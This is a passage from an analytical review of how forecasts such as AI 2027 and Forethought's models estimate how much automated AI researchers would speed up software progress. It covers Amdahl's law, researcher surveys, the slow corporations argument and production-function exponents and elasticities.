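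The truth is probably between these cases. The SC list is shorter, so overlaps have fewer chances to compound, but it has the same kinds of overlap. The researchers Forethought interviewed also estimated separate gains whose product exceeded their direct answers, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to AI 2027's list. The reduction from 5.8 to 5 therefore looks too small. A range of roughly 2.5 to 6 fits the evidence from this method better than a single value of 5.

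### The objection from Amdahl's law

A different objection is that no list of gains can add up to a large multiplier while some of the work still goes at human speed. It is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up only part of a process. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p). If 10% of researchers' work stays at human speed, research can go at most 10 times as fast.

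The limit is much lower for an SC. If coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes 100 times as fast, research goes only 1.98 times as fast. Coding would have to take about 81% of their time for the time saved to produce a fivefold speedup on its own. Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers found that coding and debugging take more time than planning research, but this doesn't show that they take close to 81%. Steve Newman adds in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* that automating 80% of an engineer's work would not be nearly enough for a fivefold speedup, because progress also depends on compute and data.

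Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law assumes the work stays the same. They imagine an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up implementing them, which takes half of researchers' time. If the experiments it chooses are three times as valuable, the lab makes three times as much progress without running any of them faster, because better choices can raise the value of every other step, including the slow ones.

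Newman responds in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* that AI research involves more than choosing and running experiments. Labs also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and better experiments don't necessarily make up for delays in all of these. He gives the example of 200 activities that each account for at least 0.1% of the work. If AI provides little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work remains slow, and research can go at most 100 times as fast. This would rule out AI 2027's values of 250 for the SIAR and 2,000 for ASI.

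Ryan Greenblatt answered in the comments that the milestones' definitions exclude this case. A SAR does all of a researcher's job at 30 times human speed, so no part remains at human speed. Even if it were no better than people at Newman's ten activities, it would do them 30 times as fast, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman agreed that his objection had depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. They then disagreed about how long it would take to build an AI that met such a demanding definition.

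For the SAR and later milestones, but not for the SC, the reply therefore rebuts the claim that unautomated work limits the multiplier. An SC is nearly the reverse of Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but implements them badly. They assume that an SC has below-median research taste, so it wouldn't make the lab's choices much better. Greenblatt accepts that the objection applies to the SC but doubts that it much affects the overall forecast. The case for a multiplier of 5 has to rest on the gains from using compute better.

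Amdahl's law is also the strictest version of the objection, because it assumes that extra work of one kind can't make up at all for a shortage of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general limit. If AI can do a share a of research tasks and people do the rest, unlimited AI labour can raise research capacity to at most

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what people could achieve alone. Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, and the formula applies when it is below 1. When σ is 0, the result is Amdahl's limit, so automating half of the tasks at most doubles capacity. When σ is 0.5, automating half of them can raise capacity fourfold.

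Kwa offers some evidence against a strict bottleneck. Anthropic reported the eightfold increase in code output in Kwa's example, comparing the second quarter of 2026 with 2021–2024. If coding had been half of the contributors' work and other tasks had been a strict bottleneck, producing more than twice as much code would have made no sense. Kwa uses plausible limits on how fast contributors code and how much time they still spend on it to conclude that σ is at least 0.5. This assumes that researchers use their time sensibly and that the extra code is similar to the old code, but AI may write longer programs for the same purpose.

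If coding becomes 100 times as fast, Kwa's formula gives a research labour speedup of 3.3 when σ is 0.5 and 10 when σ is 1. Software progress would speed up by less. A multiplier of 5 for the SC is therefore possible, but only if other research work is a weak bottleneck or there are large gains of the kind Kokotajlo and Lifland list.

### What a very large multiplier would require

Once AI can do all of the work, the main limit on the multiplier is how much a lab can learn from the compute it has. Greenblatt thinks that much better research taste and perfect implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful, although he considers AI 2027's multipliers too high overall. In *When Decades Become Days*, Newman tests the idea by working backwards from the multiplier of 2,500 that the scenario reaches with ASI. He gives one combination of improvements that would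 produce it:

- The AI chooses experiments that are 10 times as informative.
- It learns 5 times as much from each one.
- It avoids bugs that would otherwise have wasted half of the experiments, which doubles the number of useful results.
- It needs only one twenty-fifth of the compute for each experiment.

Newman considers any one of these a remarkable achievement, and a multiplier of 2,500 requires all of them or something equivalent. Working backwards lets people who know the research judge each requirement separately instead of judging a single enormous number, but it doesn't show that the total is impossible.

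If bugs waste half of the experiments, avoiding them can't provide more than a factor of 2, however intelligent the AI is. The 25-fold saving in compute is far larger than anything on the earlier lists, where the midpoints for smaller experiments multiply to 3.3 and the top ends to 6. It would also be hard to achieve for methods that only work at large scale. Choosing more informative experiments has no obvious limit, so very large multipliers depend heavily on it. But one of Forethought's interviewees argued that even this skill has a ceiling, because experimental results are noisy and past experiments give only limited guidance about what to try next.

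## Asking researchers how much faster or slower they would go

People who work on AI know how often they wait for chips and how much their lab depends on its best staff, so a forecaster can ask them how fast research would go with different colleagues or a different amount of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland based their multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) mainly on such answers, which came from two polls about compute, a survey about talent and another group's interviews. None of the questions were directly about a SAR, so Kokotajlo and Lifland had to convert the answers, and the conversions affect the result as much as the answers do.

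### Research with more or less compute

The polls asked machine learning researchers how much faster their own research would go with ten times as much compute, or how much slower with a tenth as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland call both polls informal and nonscientific.

On Twitter, 185 people answered the question about having more compute. About 26% expected to go less than 20% faster, 37% expected to go more than twice as fast, and the rest chose the option in between. The median answer is therefore between 1.2 and 2 times the current speed, probably around 1.7.

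Six AI safety researchers answered on Slack. Their median estimate was 1.18 times the current speed with ten times the compute, and 0.6 times with a tenth of the compute, where answers ranged from 0.2 to 1. The 0.6 median came from only five people. One of them expected no slowdown for theoretical research and half speed for empirical research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland counted these as two data points. Improving frontier AI is mostly empirical work, and without the theoretical answer the median would be 0.5.

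Kokotajlo and Lifland then lower the 0.6 to 0.4 for researchers at frontier labs. They reason that the safety researchers seemed to need less compute than the people on Twitter, who may need less than frontier researchers. The polls support lowering the number, since the Twitter respondents expected to gain more from extra compute. But the size of the reduction is a guess, and no group's median answer was 0.4.

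The questions could bias the answers in either direction. A safety researcher who lost most of their compute could still study models that a large lab had trained, but if the whole lab's budget shrank, there would be fewer such models to study. This suggests that individual answers understate how much a lab-wide cut would slow research. But respondents may have imagined their current projects with most of the compute removed, which would overstate the slowdown, because given time they could move to projects that need less.

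### From less compute to faster researchers

The polls are about changing the supply of compute, while a SAR changes the supply of labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland connect the two by imagining that a lab replaces every employee with a digital copy who works 30 times as fast. Each copy puts in a month of work per day, but the chips still do only a day's computing, so the copy has one-thirtieth of the compute per month of work that a human researcher would have. It gets less done in each of those months, but fits 30 of them into a calendar month.

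To go from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, they assume that every tenfold cut reduces research speed to 40% of what it was. The pace of progress with the faster staff is then

30 × 0.4^(log 30 / log 10).

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the second part as 0.22 and round the result to 7, but the second part equals 0.26, so the result should be about 7.7. The table below shows that this error matters much less than the choice of 0.4. Its last column includes the remaining steps of their calculation, which multiply the result by about 3.75.

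| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed with a thirtieth | Progress with staff 30 times as fast | Resulting SAR multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (lowest answer on Slack) | 0.09 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 0.4 (Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure) | 0.26 | 7.7 | 29 |
| 0.5 (Slack median without the theoretical answer) | 0.36 | 11 | 40 |
| 0.6 (Slack median) | 0.47 | 14 | 53 |

Extrapolating from a tenfold cut to a 30-fold one is a smaller problem. Compute seems to matter more when it is scarce, since the Slack respondents expected to lose far more speed from a 90% cut than they would gain from a tenfold increase. Going from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth should therefore slow research more than a constant rate implies. But a smooth curve through the Slack medians gives 0.42 at a thirtieth of the compute, compared with 0.47 at a constant rate, and using it would lower the 14 in the table only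 to about 12.5. The loss could be larger if many important experiments stop working below a certain scale, which a question about a tenfold cut might not reveal.

Larger extrapolations are harder to defend. After making their estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered that AI systems don't need to sleep or rest, so their speed advantage over people could arguably be 60-fold or 100-fold instead of 30-fold. Lifland would raise the estimate from 7 to about 10 for this reason. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, because working longer hours is less useful than thinking faster and because he doesn't want to extrapolate from answers about a tenfold cut to a 100-fold one. The formula would give 16 for staff who are 100 times as fast, and it quadruples the pace of progress with every further tenfold increase in speed. It therefore has no ceiling, although progress would probably level off eventually if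 compute stayed fixed.

### From faster researchers to superhuman ones

A lab with SARs differs from this imaginary lab in three ways: it has 30 times as many workers, all of them are as good as its best researcher, and they are nearly identical. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a factor for each.

They give the extra workers a factor of 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6, based on brainstorming rather than a survey. Most of the gains they thought of, such as stopping experiments early, designing them more carefully and moving to research that needs little compute, are also on the list of separate gains that produced 417. This step therefore depends on the same kind of guesswork.

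For talent, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. They had expected an answer of about 4, but the median response was 6.25. For research taste alone, the median was 3.25.

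A real company already employs its best researchers, so replacing everyone with a SAR would gain it less than the full factor of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it would gain half as much on a logarithmic scale, which gives the square root of 6.25, or 2.5, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 5. The survey doesn't show that half is the right share. If a few excellent people already choose most of a lab's important experiments, the lab may be much closer to a company staffed entirely by the best researchers than to one staffed entirely by median researchers. If only a quarter of the logarithmic gain remained, the factor would be 1.6, and the SAR's multiplier would fall from 26 to about 17.

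The 6.25 also includes better engineering, which may be worth less once the lab has a huge supply of fast engineers. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the lower 3.25 for AI beyond the SAR, because work other than engineering may be the main constraint by then. The same reasoning applies at least partly to the SAR. Using 3.25 there, with a square root of 1.8, would give a SAR multiplier of about 19.

Their later work still depends on a similar comparison. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the announcement of the AI Futures Model, lists three quantities that determine whether better research taste alone could keep progress accelerating: the ratio of top to median researchers' value per experiment, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

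The final factor in the SAR calculation is the loss of diversity, which Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" would multiply progress by somewhere between about 0.25 and 0.95. With a midpoint of about 0.5, the whole calculation is

7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26.

They report a 90% interval of 8 to 139. They give a range for every factor except the 7, even though the Slack answers behind it varied from a fivefold slowdown to no slowdown. They call this method "surveys on subquestions", but only the 7 and the 2.5 come from surveys, and both numbers include a large adjustment by Kokotajlo and Lifland.

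### The interviews about a fully automated company

Their other survey-based estimate starts from interviews that Forethought published in March 2025. A year earlier, the interviewers had spoken to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked each to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra compute to run the copies.

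The interviewers first asked how long a large project that the researcher had worked on would have taken in this scenario. They then asked about AI progress as a whole. They named a period, such as three or ten years of ordinary progress, and asked how long the automated company would need to achieve the same amount, rather than asking for a multiplier directly. The table below shows the answers converted into speedups.

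| Researcher | Past project | AI progress, shortest period discussed | AI progress, longer periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 (3 years) | 2–2.5 (10 years); 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 (5 years) | – |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly much more | 20 (60 years) | – |
| 4 | 10 | 10 (3 years) | 2.5–3.3 (10 years) |
| 5 | – | 3 (3 years) | 5–10 (10 years) |

The answers for the shortest periods have a geometric mean of 5, the figure that Kokotajlo and Lifland use, but those answers cover very different amounts of progress. The highest, 20, is an average over 60 years' worth of progress, during which the AI would improve a lot, so the speedup at the start could be far from 20. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speedups over longer periods, while researcher 4 expected the speedup to fall from 10 to about 3.

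To get from 5 to a SAR multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland make two adjustments. They double it to convert overall progress into software progress. They then multiply by the same 2.5 for talent, because the interviewees imagined copies of everyone at the company, not only of its best researcher:

5 × 2 × 2.5 = 25.

They report 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112. The more exact conversion, to 9 instead of 10, would lower the total to 22.5.

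With only five answers, the choice of average also matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a geometric mean here, but medians for the Slack poll and the talent survey. The median of the five answers is 3.3, which would give a SAR multiplier of about 17. The answers range from 1.5 to 20, which corresponds to SAR multipliers of 7.5 to 100. Even if the interviewers had chosen the five researchers at random, there would be about a 6% chance that the median view of all such researchers lay outside that range, so the wide interval that Kokotajlo and Lifland report is reasonable.

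Forethought found its interviewees through its interviewers' professional networks and says that their views are probably most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast AI progress. The friends in the talent survey may have a similar bias. These respondents know how frontier labs work, an advantage that a larger survey of outsiders would lose. But they were imagining a kind of company that none of them had seen, unlike employees who report how much AI already speeds up their work. METR's pilot survey on a threefold acceleration was somewhat larger, with eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts). It asked how likely such an acceleration was, so its answers don't provide a multiplier for a particular milestone.

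The interviewers also asked about separate gains, such as experiments without bugs, better experimental design, smaller experiments and better use of resources. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply each researcher's gains together and calculate a geometric mean of 14, nearly three times that of the direct answers. Much of this difference comes from researcher 3, whose four gains multiply to at least 400, compared with a direct answer of 20. Researcher 5's gains multiply to only about 1.5, less than the direct answer of 3. Some other researchers described certain gains only in words, such as "massively speeds things up", so any product for them requires interpretation.

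The two sets of answers also measure different things. Unless a researcher said otherwise, a separate gain referred only to the experimental part of a project, so by Amdahl's law the whole project would speed up by less. The direct answers are therefore a better basis for a multiplier than the figure of 14, which does not estimate overall progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that their two survey-based methods gave such similar results, 26 and 24. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for talent, so an error in it would affect both equally. The interview estimate is also based on copies of every employee, who would be as diverse as the present staff. A workforce of SARs would be less diverse, so this estimate needs the same reduction for lost diversity as the other one, but Kokotajlo and Lifland don't apply it. With a factor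 of 0.5, the interview estimate falls to about 12, half of what the other method gives.

### The slow corporations argument

A lab where everyone works 50 times as fast is hard to imagine, so Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment starts with a slower lab, where researchers may find it easier to judge how much they would lose. Their post, written mostly by Greenblatt, compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

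| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a frontier AI company | Similar to a frontier AI company that has hired quickly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp represents a future frontier AI company, and AutomatedCorp the same company after AI has taken over its research. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which the AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. It has fewer chips because the same total compute is spread over more working time.

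Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, so it would get at least ten times as much done with the same compute. He argues that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also bring a speedup of at least about 10, because that step is similar or larger in each respect. His best guess is 20.

Greenblatt's estimate of 20 is close to AI 2027's 25 for the SAR, but the two are not independent. He took AutomatedCorp's speed and number of researchers largely from the SARs in AI 2027, though he says he gets similar figures himself, and Lifland worked on both forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed. AutomatedCorp has more workers, and they are faster. Greenblatt also supposes that their lack of diversity isn't a serious problem. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions, his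 estimate would probably be lower than 20.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might not be symmetric. They make SlowCorp's workforce only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger, because extra workers become less useful as a company grows. They also suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one, because people need time to start a project and switch between tasks, so one week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Losing a lab's few best researchers could also hurt more than having many more of them would help.

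A commenter on the post raised a more serious asymmetry. AI labs have adapted their methods to the amounts of labour and compute they have now. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for every researcher, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500, and nobody today would know how to use so many. It also couldn't complete an ordinary large training run, which takes more than a week. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated far more of its routine testing. The commenter said it would still be slower than NormalCorp but could not guess by how much.

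If this is right, part of SlowCorp's disadvantage comes from being unprepared, and AutomatedCorp has no corresponding advantage. Suppose NormalCorp is ten times as productive as SlowCorp but would be only three times as productive as a slow company that had time to adapt. The comparison would then support a speedup from automation of about 3 rather than 10.

The post partly anticipates this objection. Greenblatt points out that the compute used in AI research has grown more than 10-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, so research clearly doesn't depend on one narrow ratio of compute to labour. The commenter replied that this growth was gradual and gave the field time to adapt. AutomatedCorp would also have plenty of working time to adapt, so the commenter expected the problem to affect mainly SlowCorp.

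Greenblatt's better answer is another thought experiment in the post, about aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times slower, and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. These aliens would have adapted to working this way, and human-level researchers would seem to them much as automated researchers seem to us. Unless we have a specific reason to think that extra labour stops being useful at exactly the human level, we should expect automated researchers to speed us up about as much as human-level researchers would speed up the aliens. This version avoids the problem of adaptation, but it no longer supports the estimate of 10, because nobody has seen how quickly a well-adapted slow lab would make progress. The argument therefore supports a substantial speedup but doesn't show whether it would be closer to 5 or to 20.

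Another commenter thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a twentyfold one, because large projects are hard to divide among many workers and a thousand research groups might make the same discoveries repeatedly. Greenblatt replied that even with a harsh penalty for working in parallel, 50 times as many workers would help about as much as a fivefold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp's workers are also 50 times as fast. Greenblatt had asked readers to ignore effects such as the slow movement of data between chips when a training run uses too many of them, but one commenter found this impossible. People's answers may therefore partly reflect details that the thought experiment is supposed to exclude.

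Another objection was that progress may depend on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the scale of its largest models, not on its total compute. That number hasn't grown nearly as much as compute, because the largest models have grown too. A lab might never find the methods that only work at large scale, however many small experiments it ran. Greenblatt suggested that an automated lab could respond by aiming for a smaller final model, so that it could run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this might mean using a thousandth of the training compute, a loss equal to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The other commenter agreed that this could work. If the lab then improved its software 20 times as fast as usual, it could make up four years of progress in about ten weeks.

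## Calculating the speedup from exponents for labour, speed and compute

A modeller can also calculate a multiplier with a production function, a formula from growth economics that relates research inputs to the pace of progress. Forethought uses one to estimate the speedup from ASARA, which multiplies the number of researchers and their thinking speed by 30 each. The result depends on two exponents that nobody has measured well and on an assumption about how far labour can replace compute.

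### Forethought's calculation

Let N be the number of researchers working at once, v the speed at which each of them thinks, C the lab's experiment compute and S the level that its software has already reached. Then

pace of software progress = k × (v × N^λ)^α × C^(1 − α) × S^(−β).

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent β is positive, so as software improves, the last term shrinks and further improvements become harder to find.

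The labour exponent, α, sets how much cognitive labour counts relative to compute. Forethought sets it to 0.5, so doubling everyone's thinking speed multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.5, or 1.41, and doubling experiment compute does the same. The parallelization exponent, λ, reduces the value of extra researchers because they get in each other's way. Forethought sets it to 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers helps as much as making the existing ones 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast.

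A progress multiplier compares two projects with the same compute and software, so k, C and S cancel out and only labour is left:

- Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3, or about 2.8.
- Thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5.
- Together they multiply it by about 15.

Forethought's baseline is the actual pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. The figure of 15 is therefore correct only if ordinary progress would have continued at that pace until ASARA arrived, with growth in staff and compute offsetting the growing difficulty of research.

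### Why only the number of researchers is penalised

Two researchers may try the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's results, but a single researcher who thinks twice as fast avoids both problems. If the people and chips in a lab all ran twice as fast, research should go exactly twice as fast. The formula satisfies this condition because the exponents on speed and compute add up to 1.

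The main equation in Forethought's simulation doesn't satisfy it. There, λ applies to all research input, including compute:

pace = k × (L^α × C^(1 − α))^λ × S^(−β).

ASARA provides 900 times as much labour, so L is 900 and the multiplier is 900^0.3, or about 8. Without any penalty, the exponent would be 0.5 and the multiplier would be 30, so the choice of exponent can change the result almost fourfold.

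The two equations agree if they measure labour in the same units. In the simulation, Forethought converts every improvement in AI into the number of extra parallel copies that would help as much. By that measure, a 30-fold increase in speed is worth 30^(1/0.6), or about 290, times as many copies. L then rises by a factor of 30 × 290, or about 8,700, and the main equation also gives 15. The 8 comes from counting a 30-fold increase in speed as only 30 times as many copies, so 15 is the right answer for these exponents.

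### Survey answers as exponents

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate from the compute polls can be written in the same form. They assumed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would go 0.4 times as fast, which implies an exponent on compute of −log₁₀ 0.4, or about 0.40, and leaves 0.60 for serial speed. Their factor of 3 for 30 times as many workers implies an exponent on the number of workers of log 3 / log 30, or 0.32. This is close to Forethought's 0.3, and dividing it by 0.60 gives a λ of 0.54.

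With these exponents, ASARA would make software progress about 23 times faster, or 21 times with Kokotajlo and Lifland's rounding. Most of the difference from Forethought's figure of 15 comes from the exponent on speed. An α of 0.5 means researchers with a tenth of the compute would go about 0.32 times as fast, which is slower than the 0.4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose and much slower than the Slack median of 0.6.

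No constant exponent on compute fits both Slack medians. The median answer for losing 90% of one's compute implies an exponent of 0.22, while the median answer for having ten times as much implies 0.07. The right exponent could be higher than either for many AI researchers with very little compute each.

### Evidence for the labour exponent

Forethought assumes an α of 0.5 and does not derive it from data. Labs' spending could help estimate it. A company that spends its research budget well splits it between staff and chips so that an extra dollar would be equally productive on either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that each input's share of spending then equals its exponent. If the company doesn't spend well, the share still shows what its managers believe about the exponent.

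They cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of training AI models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead uses US data on research and development across the economy, where labour accounts for about 70% of spending. The table shows the multiplier for ASARA with each value and a λ of 0.6.

| Basis for α | α | Multiplier for ASARA |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries as a share of the cost of training AI models | 0.33 | 6 |
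| Forethought's assumption | 0.5 | 15 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted poll answer | 0.6 | 26 |
| Labour as a share of all US research spending | 0.7 | 45 |
| Slack median without adjustment | 0.78 | 69 |

The economy-wide figure is the least relevant, because most research needs far less compute than AI research does. The figure for AI models is more relevant but probably too low as a value for α. Labs pay to add researchers rather than to speed them up, so the salary share depends on λ as well as α. If λ is 0.6, a salary share of one third corresponds to an α of about 0.45 and a multiplier of about 12.

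### Evidence for the parallelization exponent

The evidence for λ is weaker still. Forethought says it knows of no good evidence and refers readers to the discussion of the parallelization penalty in Davidson's 2023 model. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range of 1.5 to 6 for the gain from extra workers is compatible with any λ from 0.2 to 0.9.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that past growth in research staff and software reveals λ only in combination with other exponents. Suppose research input and software have both grown steadily at the same rate. In Forethought's main equation, a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.6 would explain this, but so would a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.3. In the first case, adding researchers speeds up progress a lot but improvements quickly become harder to find, while in the second, both effects are weak. A sudden 30-fold increase in research input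 would make progress 7.7 times faster in the first case and 2.8 times faster in the second.

### How far labour can replace compute

The formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for limited compute. It sets the elasticity of substitution between them to 1. Below 1, the two inputs are complements, and progress approaches a ceiling as labour grows and compute stays fixed. A more general formula, which leaves out the difficulty term, allows any elasticity σ:

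pace = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows how many times faster progress would be at four elasticities, with C fixed at its present level. The fourth column applies the λ penalty of 0.6 to the number of workers.

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 900 times the labour | ASARA with λ = 0.6 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 30 | 15 | None |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 7.5 | 32 |
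| 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The choice of elasticity hardly affects the speedup when labour doubles, but changes it 15-fold when labour is multiplied by 900. A lab could therefore double its staff, measure the result carefully and still not know which row of the table describes its research. At the lower elasticities, λ barely affects the result because compute is already the limit.

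The ceilings also depend on the weights, which are assumed equal here, meaning that labs currently gain as much from 1% more compute as from 1% more labour. If compute's weight were one third, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.67 would be 9 instead of 4, and if it were one eighth, the ceiling would be 64. The two Slack medians fit an elasticity of about 0.63 and a weight on compute of about 0.12, which give a ceiling of about 38. Six people's guesses are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that a low elasticity doesn't necessarily mean a small multiplier.

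### Estimates of the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so if the two are good substitutes, labs should have used much more compute per employee.

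In the baseline model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in the price of labour relative to compute goes with about 28% more compute per employee, and compute would not put a ceiling on the speedup.

Their other model assumes that research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. Compute became cheaper, but these models grew so much that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. This model's estimated elasticity is −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

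Forecasts should not rely heavily on either number. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and their staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates would be unaffected if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. This is especially a problem for the estimate based on large experiments, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of those experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

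The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the implied relationship from substitutes to complements, although the new estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But if labour and compute have equal weights, doubling one of them increases progress by 41% when the elasticity is 1 and by 33% when it is 0.5, so managers would have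 to tell these two gains apart. Larger changes in labour or compute would be more informative, and agents would make them affordable.

Other models use elasticities from the wider economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that growth models of AI use values between 0.5 and 0.67, and it uses 0.61 as its baseline, with a range from 0 to 0.83. These values describe how well one research task can replace another, and the paper deliberately leaves out experiment compute. Applying 0.61 to labour and compute with equal weights would limit the speedup to about 3, but nothing in the paper supports that use. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to more tasks quickly enough. This result is about whether growth eventually explodes,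 so it doesn't give the size of the speedup at a particular milestone.

### Doubts about a hard compute bottleneck

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson argues that estimates from other industries make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. For example, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing would limit the speedup to a factor of about 5 with equal weights. Such estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

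Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because companies need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory might take years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also choose whichever route to better AI, such as better data or scaffolding, needs the least compute, so a bottleneck on one route would not necessarily stop progress on the others.

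Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. One critic of the slow corporations argument suggested that progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest models. If so, the efficiency gains wouldn't help, because labs use them to make those models better too. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over the past ten years, while algorithmic progress has not slowed.

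This is good evidence that large experiments have not been the main constraint so far. It doesn't show that they would remain plentiful with 900 times the labour. A lab that has more large experiments than its staff can use could lose some without slowing down, but would still run short of them after automation.

Davidson also rejects low elasticities because of the ceilings they imply. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress by a factor of less than 10, and somewhat implausible that the factor would be below 30. He therefore considers an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 most likely. But his view of the ceiling comes from thinking about what abundant labour could do and from talking to AI researchers about it, so a multiplier calculated from his range is not independent of the lists of gains and the interviews.

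Davidson considers the differences within this range small until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That may be reasonable when forecasting how far software progress can go, but at ASARA the range is already wide enough to halve Forethought's multiplier of 15, or to reduce the unpenalised multiplier from 30 to 10.

### A ceiling on parallel work

Even with unlimited compute, it is implausible that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast. A constant λ implies that it could, because each doubling of the number of researchers multiplies the pace by the same amount. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements,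 probably several times over.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposes that the amount of research effort a field can use at any moment is limited. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Effective research input is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb.

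Two features of AI research create the limit. Experiments have serial depth: many steps in a training run can't begin until earlier ones finish. More chips therefore allow more runs but don't necessarily make each run shorter. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AIs doing research may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a lot once, when AIs replace human researchers, but after that, raising it further takes more research.

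What happens after automation depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research input, it makes no difference, and the standard models are right.
- If it rises faster than technology as a whole but more slowly than research input, progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer to do so.
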